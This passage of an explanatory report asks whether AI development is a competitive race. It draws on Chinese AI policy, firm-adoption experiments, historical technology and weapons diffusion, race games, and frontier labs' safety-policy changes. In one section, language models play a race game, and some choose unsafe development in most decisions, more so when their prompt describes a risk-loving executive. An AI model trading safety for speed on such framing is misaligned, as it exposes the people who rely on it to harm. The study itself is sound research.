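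Specialists on Chinese policy read the plans the same way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national priority. The two writers saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer wrote in 2026 that the government had made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

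There is also evidence on the other side. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A government that saw AI as an ordinary useful technology would have less reason to give such advice.

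Chinese AI companies' low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because they have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on AGI would make little sense for Chinese companies under these constraints. If they had more chips, their strategy might change.

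The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is also weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because the United States doesn't have one either. A congressional commission recommended one in 2024, but private companies still do the racing, and Chinese companies can also race towards AGI without a state project. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that China's government wants to lead in using AI, and that some Chinese companies want to build AGI but have far less to spend on it than their American rivals. That doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would make an all-out effort once it understood what was coming, but it does mean that he was describing a future race.

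### The companies' race, and how calls to slow down look from China

Other writers think the race is already obvious. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. The critics mostly agree with him about the race among companies. American developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This could simply mean they expect large profits, but their leaders also say competition makes it hard to slow down. These leaders used to cite China mainly when they wanted fewer rules. Since September 2026, several of them have been asking for limits on their own work, which is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

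If the race is mainly between American companies, the US government could make them all slow down together. Fear of China is the main argument against using that power. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not pause AI development without losing its competitive edge over China. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

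Some Chinese commentators see the American calls to slow down as part of the contest. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who think Johnson and Amodei both want to contain China. One, Ma Jihua, predicts no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it continues. Another, Zhou Mi, says Americans assume other countries would treat them the way they would treat other countries.

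Ma's prediction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model for months. But the suspicion of containment has some basis. Amodei's plan would tighten chip controls on China and widen the American lead, so a Chinese official may see it as an invitation to accept second place.

American statements can also weaken people in China who favour caution. The Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025, a few days before a major AI conference in Shanghai. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at the conference said this made things very hard for those in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

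## Do firms and states adopt because their rivals have?

People who want to win a race and people who want to prevent one usually agree that when one side adopts a technology, it pushes the other to adopt it too. This is hard to test because rivals buy from the same suppliers, pay similar wages and read the same trade press. If the price of a robot arm falls from $100,000 to $60,000, two competing factories may each buy one that year, and each might have done so even if the other had closed.

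The timing of adoption is weak evidence of whether firms respond to their rivals. If factory B buys a robot a year after factory A, it may be responding to A, or it may be a smaller factory for which robots took another year to become worthwhile. Even if A and B do influence each other, adopting at similar times doesn't show how much each influences the other.

B may also adopt because it sees that A's robots work and concludes that its own would too. This is learning rather than rivalry, since B would have learned as much from a similar factory that sold to different customers. A firm that discovers a useful machine this way is better off, whereas competitive pressure can leave every adopter poorer.

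Researchers therefore look for something that changes one firm's adoption, or its rivals' beliefs about it, without affecting those rivals in any other way. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. Bloom and colleagues used changes in American tax incentives for research. Lin, studying electronic medical records, used the fact that many American hospitals belong to chains. A chain may bring such records to one hospital because it already uses them in other cities, which is unrelated to that hospital's local competitors.

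### Telling firms about their competitors

Cullen and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what firms knew about their rivals. In early 2025, they ran an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms estimated how many similar companies used AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the actual share for their sector and size class, based on the previous year's answers. Afterward, all the firms said what share of competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to use them themselves. Because the split was random, the two halves faced the same prices and news on average.

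Most firms had underestimated how widely their competitors had adopted. Among the half of firms that were given no figure, 93 per cent guessed at least 2.5 percentage points too low, and the average guess was 24.6 points too low. American analysts, by contrast, overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent. It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent. About 23 per cent of firms already used robots, so if all of them meant to continue, the information increased planned new adoption by nearly half.

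Robot plans rose by 6.7 points and expectations by 8.1, a ratio of 0.83. Using a method that gives more weight to firms whose guesses were less accurate, Cullen and colleagues estimate that each extra point of expected adoption by competitors adds 0.704 points to a firm's own probability of adopting robots. An effect that large could make adoption self-reinforcing. If a subsidy led 10 more firms in every 100 to buy robots, and firms kept responding to one another at this rate, another 7 would follow, then 5 more, and so on to a total of about 34, including the first 10. But this would require firms to notice each new purchase, and they clearly don't watch their competitors that closely, since they underestimate their competitors' adoption by 25 points.

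The information had no significant effect on plans to use AI. It raised them by an estimated 2.1 points for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, and lowered them by 0.2 points for generative AI, which produces text or images. The margins of error include rises of about 7 and 5 points, so firms may still respond to their rivals' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may feel less urgency about AI because most of those using it were only experimenting. The survey's design may also have contributed, because it gave each firm a single figure for AI and robots together. A manufacturer that heard that half its competitors used one or the other may have thought mainly of robots.

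A belief that firms in general are rushing to adopt cannot explain most of the plans for AI. Among the half of firms given no figure, 48 per cent planned to use predictive AI by 2027 and 52 per cent generative AI, yet on average they expected only 19 per cent of their competitors to use any of these technologies. Some may still have hoped to get ahead of their rivals or worried about one particular competitor.

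### Domestic and foreign competitors

In a second experiment, which dealt only with AI, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries at the end of 2025. They gave a random half of the firms two figures: the share of similar firms in their own country that had invested in AI, and the share in Germany, France and Italy. All the firms then said how much of their total investment over the next twelve months would go to AI. The average was 10.13 per cent among firms given the figures and 8.33 per cent among the rest.

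Each informed firm received both figures, so Baumann and colleagues separated their effects by comparing firms that had made different mistakes. A firm that had guessed correctly about its own country but too low about the other three learned something new only about foreign firms. They found that a one-point rise in the share of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.22 points, not significantly different from zero. The information raised expectations about domestic firms by 4.3 points and about foreign firms by 3.3. Combined with the two estimates, these changes imply an increase of about 1.7 points in planned AI share, close to the 1.8 they measured.

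| | Cullen and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | About 3,080 in Italy | 3,316 in twelve countries |
| **Information given** | Share of similar firms using AI or robots | Shares of similar firms investing in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy |
| **Plans measured** | Whether the firm would use each technology by 2027 | Share of the next year's investment going to AI |
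| **Change in plans** | Robots up 6.7 points, AI not significant | AI share up 1.8 points |
| **Effect of one more point of expected adoption by peers** | 0.70 points for robots | 0.57 points for domestic peers, not significant for foreign ones |

The experiments asked different questions about AI, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The Italian survey asked whether a firm would use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much it would spend. When they looked only at whether firms planned to spend anything on AI, they too found no significant effect. Even among firms that got no figures, 78 per cent planned to spend something, which left little room for an increase. Competitors may therefore influence how much a firm invests in AI more than whether it tries it.

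Neither experiment cleanly separates competition from learning. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rivals, so competitive pressure should have a larger effect in markets with many firms. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern, with a domestic peer effect of 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, though the 0.80 estimate is statistically weak. In Italy, the effect on robot plans was somewhat larger in concentrated markets, but the difference was not significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must account for part of their result.

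The lack of response to foreign firms could also fit either explanation. A bakery in Lisbon does not compete with one in Lyon, and it may not learn much from the Lyon bakery either if the two work under different conditions. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that companies adopt AI because foreign companies have. But the experiment's foreign rivals came from only a few large European economies, so it did not test how firms respond to competitors in the United States or China. For firms in Germany, France and Italy, the "foreign" figure also included their own country.

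Both experiments measured plans rather than purchases. A firm may later find that robots are too expensive, fail to get a loan or change its mind. A manager who has just heard that competitors are ahead may also name a higher figure to avoid seeming backward. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the same managers did not raise their plans for AI. That evidence is weaker if managers took the combined figure to be mainly about robots. The European result is better evidence against this explanation, since a manager who wanted to look modern should have reacted to foreign firms as well as domestic ones. Three of the researchers worked on both studies. The Italian team hopes to use later surveys, customs records and tax records to see whether firms actually bought robots.

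### Machine tools, bank services and trading speed

Studies of actual purchases avoid the problem with plans but bring back the problem of shared causes. In *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, Karshenas and Stoneman (1993) examined how computer-controlled machine tools spread through British engineering. To compare four explanations in a single model, they estimated how the chance that a firm without the machines would buy them changed with the firm's characteristics, the machines' cost and the number of firms already using them.

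A rank effect means that firms differ in how much they gain. Large firms may buy first, and smaller ones follow as the price falls, with no influence between them. An epidemic effect means that knowledge spreads from users to non-users, like an infection. Suppose there are 100 firms, *S* of which have the machine, and the number of new buyers in a year is

0.5 × (*S*/100) × (100 − *S*).

In the model, there are 4.5 new buyers a year when there are 10 users, 12.5 when there are 50, and 4.5 again when there are 90. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which can look like a race even though nobody in the model is trying to beat anyone.

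The other two explanations involve rivalry. Under a stock effect, each new user lowers the price of the industry's output, so the machine is less profitable for the next buyer and adoption is a strategic substitute. Under an order effect, early buyers get something later ones cannot, such as the best sites or the few workers who know how to run the machines, so a firm that expects many others to buy soon has a reason to hurry.

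Karshenas and Stoneman found strong evidence for rank and epidemic effects and little for stock or order effects. Firm size, industry growth, learning, the machines' cost, and expected changes in that cost best explained which firms bought and when. This counts against the idea that engineering firms were racing for a limited advantage. Other kinds of competitive pressure may still have mattered, because an epidemic effect includes anything that makes adoption more likely as the number of users grows. Karshenas and Stoneman note that writers have justified epidemic models by emulation and competition as well as by the spread of information.

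Later researchers looked for stock and order effects in other industries, mostly without success. Fusaro (2009), in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption*, found order effects, and possibly stock effects, in the spread of bounce protection, a service in which a bank pays cheques that a customer's account can't cover. Fusaro also refined the earlier method, so it is hard to tell whether banks behave differently from engineering firms or whether the older test missed such effects.

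Rivalry is easiest to see in high-frequency trading, because being a few millionths of a second faster has almost no use except to beat someone else. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races using London Stock Exchange message records, which include failed attempts to trade and so identify the losers of each race as well as the winner. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price change, but together the races acted like a tax of about £5 on every £100,000 traded. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide, and that a market design without such races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

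The study measured the cost of the race but did not trace any firm's purchase of faster equipment to a rival's. Even in this market, most traders have not joined the race. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, which suggests that most other investors accept the small cost the race imposes on them instead of paying to compete.

### States and the spread of technology

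Nobody can run an experiment like the Italian one on governments, so the evidence about states comes from history. For example, Milner and Solstad found that adoption was about 31 per cent faster when power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average.

Changes in the concentration of power helped predict adoption over the next one to four years, but changes in adoption did not help predict concentration. This makes it less likely that the link arose because new technology spread power more evenly. Some other change could still have affected power first and adoption later.

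The spread of democracy may account for part of the link between concentration and technology adoption. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster as they became more democratic. When they compared whole years instead of countries, controlling for the world's average level of democracy reduced the estimated effect of concentration by about a third, though the effect was still clear. That comparison covers only 188 years, and neighbouring years resemble each other, so it contains less independent evidence than the about 80,000 observations in their main analysis might suggest.

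Two further results fit the idea that states adopt technology for security. The link between evenly spread power and adoption was about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. States also responded more to adoption in nearby countries when power was more evenly spread. The second result is the closest the study comes to testing imitation, because its main measure is how evenly power is spread, and a state can feel threatened by a neighbour that has not adopted anything new.

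For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways, and attempts to build them with private money failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

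Foreign danger clearly influenced this decision, but Sweden was reacting more to a war than to a rival's railways, whose military use people had understood for years. The case also fits the statistical result only loosely. Between 1845 and 1853 the concentration of power fell by a third of a standard deviation, which by Milner and Solstad's main estimate would raise yearly growth in a technology's use by less than half a percentage point. Sweden went from no railways to a national programme, so the war probably mattered much more than the gradual shift in power.

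States may also follow their neighbours simply because people meet and talk. Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg (2012), in *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology*, show that a simple model of human contact can account for the effect of distance on adoption. For a typical technology, they estimate that contact falls by 73 per cent with every 1,000 kilometres, so a country 2,000 kilometres away would have only about 7 per cent as much contact as a country next door. The effect of distance fades with time, as one would expect if knowledge eventually reaches everyone. Because neighbours are often rivals too, it is hard to tell from a map of adoption whether states adopted out of fear of their rivals or because they learned about the technology through contact.

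### Weapons before the industrial age

Rivalry should be easier to see in military technology, since armies use it against each other. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, followed 46 military technologies in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years, ending with the Industrial Revolution. Regions had more advanced weapons and defences if they were close to the Silk Routes linking eastern and western Eurasia, if iron and cavalry had reached them, and if their languages were related to those of well-armed societies. Growth in the world's population also predicted better military technology everywhere. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no consistent difference.

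Cavalry is the best example of competitive pressure. Mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened the farming societies to the south, which responded by improving their armour and fortifications and taking up riding themselves. Turchin and colleagues argue that once a weapon had proved effective, nearby societies had to adopt it or risk destruction.

Their statistics cannot confirm that fear was the reason, because a region near the Silk Routes had both more enemies to worry about and more chances to hear about new weapons. Being close to other well-armed regions did not improve the predictions once the model included these other factors, although neighbours would normally be the most dangerous rivals.

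The study also records, century by century, the technology of whichever society occupied a region. If an army with iron swords conquers people with bronze ones, the region gains iron even though its previous rulers never adopted it. Turchin and colleagues leave the task of separating adoption from conquest to future research. Either process would fit the theory that rivalry selects adopters, but only adoption shows that states imitate their rivals.

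### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer a sharper test of whether states imitate their rivals, because historians know roughly when each state acquired them and few technologies threaten rivals more. In March 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine did, not counting South Africa, which had built six bombs and then dismantled them.

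Some of the nine were clearly responding to rivals. The Soviet Union sped up its programme after the United States used the bomb in 1945. India became more interested in building a bomb after China's first test in 1964. Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and pushed harder after India's first test in 1974. When India tested several more weapons in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own within three weeks. Even in Pakistan's case, a rival's bomb was only part of the reason, since the programme began before India had tested anything.

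A list of nuclear states leaves out the countries that had nuclear-armed rivals but never built a bomb. West Germany faced the Soviet Union, Japan faced the Soviet Union and China, and Egypt faced Israel. South Korea and Taiwan started work on a bomb and then stopped. The political scientist Philipp Bleek studied whether one state's nuclear weapons lead others to acquire them and concluded that they rarely do.

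The pressure to follow may still have been strong in some of these countries. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, which made holding out much less dangerous. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the two superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology despite their rivalry. A state that wanted a bomb also needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either requires large, expensive plants, which other countries could refuse to help build.

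The gap between the 15 to 25 nuclear states in Kennedy's forecast and the actual nine is therefore a poor measure of how weak imitation was. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if such efforts failed, and governments spent the following years trying to prevent it. The gap includes states that never felt much need to match a rival, as well as states that did but found protection or ran into obstacles. A fairer test would compare states whose rivals acquired the bomb with similar states whose rivals did not, but there are so few nuclear powers that one or two different decisions could change the answer.

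## Does competition make people and companies cut safety?

A company can follow its rivals in adopting robots without becoming careless about them. Testing whether competition also makes people careless would require comparing the risks they take with and without a rival. The closest experiment on AI gave every player a rival, so it shows how people behave in a race but not whether the race causes that behavior.

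### A race game played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players. Unsafe development paid more in every round and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level split the prize. The winner could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

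Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players who took bigger gambles in a separate task to play differently from cautious ones. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, although a winner who did so had a 34 per cent chance of losing everything in the lower-risk group and a 50 per cent chance in the higher-risk group.

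The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum later, and it played unsafely 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. The difference in unsafe play was not significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The rules help to explain why unsafe play was so common. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and a player's rival always plays safely. The player earns 59 points by also playing safely, including half the prize. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize and, even at the highest maximum risk, brings only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points. A player who is far behind has even less reason to be careful, because only winners can lose their earnings.

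Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not predicted, and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. By one of their main estimates, a player who was otherwise equally likely to make either choice would play unsafely about 65 per cent of the time after a rival's unsafe move. But this pattern may partly reflect some pairs taking more risks than others. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline, the figure fell to 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

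The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had made safe moves, players who were further behind were more likely to make an unsafe one. This result was just significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, with the usual cut-off at 0.05) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, players who were ahead took slightly more risks than those who were behind.

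Someone developing alone might have taken the same risks, since unsafe moves paid more in every round. A setback also cost one player only a few pounds and harmed nobody else. People might be more careful if other people's lives were at stake, or less careful because somebody else would bear the loss.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, did vary the level of competition, though they measured spending on research rather than safety. Players again worked in pairs, and whoever was a step ahead took all the profit. When the two were level, they shared the full profit in one version, shared half of it in another, and earned nothing in the most competitive version. Tougher competition made level players invest more and players who were behind invest less, especially when the game was likely to end soon. Catching up cost money in this game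 and brought little reward under tough competition, whereas in the AI race game the moves that let a player catch up also paid more. Whether falling behind makes people reckless or makes them give up may therefore depend on how much it costs to catch up.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the AI race game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. People played unsafely 56 per cent of the time, and they varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did.

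Similar averages can also come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as people. In a statistical model of what players did next, the rival's last move was by far the best predictor for people, with 48 per cent of the total weight, but it had only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the risk, playing unsafely in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

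A few words in a model's instructions could affect how safely it played more than the state of the race did. When Pham and colleagues changed how a company's executive was described, from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no such consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

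A model can produce plausible moves without understanding how they affect the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people behave under competition. They are more relevant to companies that let AI agents make development decisions, since one sentence about the company's attitude to risk could change those decisions almost completely.

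### Role-playing the race

Simulation exercises give people more freedom. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between 2020 and 2024. Small teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some of their choices secret.

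Companies almost always ended up racing when their research was public. Players in charge of companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often put off safety work until the end. In almost every game, the person running it offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of the players understood the danger, and in at least 10 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance.

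But the game gives teams reasons to go ahead. They have victory conditions to meet, several of them often reach the most advanced AI on the last turn, and a roll of the dice decides whether it is safe. A team gains little by waiting at that point, and nobody is actually hurt if the roll goes badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The games suggest that knowing about a danger is not enough to make people stop when the rules reward finishing, but they cannot show how often a real company would make the same choice.

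### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

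If the report is right, testers had much less time, but that alone does not show that the tests were worse or that competition was the reason for the shorter time. A company that releases several models a year has less time to test each one than a company that releases one, even without competitors. Many of those models are also modest updates of earlier ones. And a monopolist that had spent billions on a model would still want to start selling it.

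An earlier case has a more direct link to a rival. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. A record of testing times across many releases would be better evidence, because it would show whether they shrank when a competitor was about to launch something.

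### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies sometimes cite competition as a reason for changing their safety rules. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

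Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it published the new policy. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that some of the safeguards planned for more capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

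Unclear thresholds would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. So would some of the security measures, because RAND considers it impossible at present to protect against the most capable state hackers. A monopolist that had made Anthropic's promise might also have had to choose between stopping and rewriting it. But it would have lost less by stopping, since nobody could have taken its customers or its place at the frontier in the meantime. Competition probably made the promise harder to keep, even if it was not the only reason for dropping it. The commentator thezvi similarly thought, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but did not seem wrong.

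The change also mainly removed a promise about the future. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it fears a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, but that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what it expected its rivals to do, which is harder to check than what they had already done.

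The policy still contains promises of delays or better safeguards, but they depend on what competitors do. They mostly apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will very soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon** | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
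| **Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety** | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| **A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when competitive pressure should be strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such cases too, but it has not promised to do so.

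In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

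The reasoning behind such a clause is that keeping a dangerous ability out of one more product prevents less harm if the ability is already freely available. This is true of some abilities, but a second supplier can still make misuse cheaper or easier. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Its conditions limit how far those standards could fall, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

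Such a clause is a plan, so it doesn't show that a company has weakened any safeguard. Competition also wasn't the only reason OpenAI updated its framework. *Preparedness Framework v2* explains that OpenAI's models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, and that stronger ones would need more planning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in response to new laws, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

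### The Boeing 737 MAX

The history of the Boeing 737 MAX is much better documented, because two crashes led to official investigations that made internal records public. In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular plane with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, announced an order for 260 Airbus planes alongside 200 from Boeing. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead, which would be quicker and cheaper.

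Airlines did not want to pay for their 737 pilots to train in simulators before flying the new version. Boeing was so confident regulators would not require this training that it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they did. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. The company later left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

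MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. False readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of one plane in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule for the 737 MAX. It was equally critical of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

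Competition clearly explains why Boeing was in a hurry and why it wanted to avoid new pilot training. It explains less fully why MCAS relied on one sensor and why the company withheld information from regulators and pilots. Airbus faced the same rivalry, and the A320neo had no comparable disaster. A regulator that understood MCAS could have required a second sensor without making Boeing abandon the plane, so weak oversight mattered as much as the race.

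### When customers reward safety

Boeing's haste was also expensive. By January 2020 the company estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. Its deliveries had fallen from 806 planes in 2018 to 380 in 2019, when Airbus delivered 863. A company that expected such losses would have a strong commercial reason to be careful, but Boeing's losses came only after the crashes, and managers under deadline pressure may give little weight to an unlikely disaster several years away.

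Some safety work makes a product better from the start. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Researchers had developed this kind of training partly to make AI do what people intend. It became a standard part of building commercial chatbots, and a developer that skipped it would have fallen behind.

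Rivals can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023. It also says that the stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons it introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies now use similar filters. This is the company's own account, and some of its competitors might have acted anyway. Still, it is evidence that competition doesn't always push standards down.

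Whether competition raises or lowers safety depends partly on who would be harmed. When the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a tougher crash test in 2012, only three of the first eleven cars did well. Carmakers soon redesigned their models, because buyers could see the ratings and would be the ones hurt in a crash. Emissions tests are different, because drivers want to pass and other people breathe the fumes. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

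Competition gives AI companies reasons to improve some kinds of safety and to cut others. A business that buys an AI system will pay for one that makes fewer mistakes and doesn't leak its data. It gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a weapon, and it may switch to a competitor if the filter also blocks its harmless requests.

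## Have rivals managed to hold back together?

An AI company that blocks dangerous requests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if both blocked them, neither would lose customers to the other. In theory, rivals can keep up this restraint without an enforcer if they fear the same danger and can see what the others are doing. There are few clear examples of this, and several of those usually cited are weaker than they look.

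AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has studied technologies that people had incentives to use but didn't. Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down AI lists several, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. These cases are evidence that people don't always build whatever is useful. But a case shows restraint in a race only if someone could have gained on a rival by going ahead.

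In many cases where rivals held back, they gave up little by doing so. Nobody has shown a cloned human baby since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, but a government that cloned people would gain no advantage over its rivals for at least twenty years. A country could probably cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would cool its rivals too. Covid-19 vaccines offered a much larger reward. In 2020 a company could in principle have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers to learn sooner whether its vaccine worked. None did, but regulators oversaw all the companies, and the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials of the leading vaccines gave results in about four months.

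### The Asilomar conference

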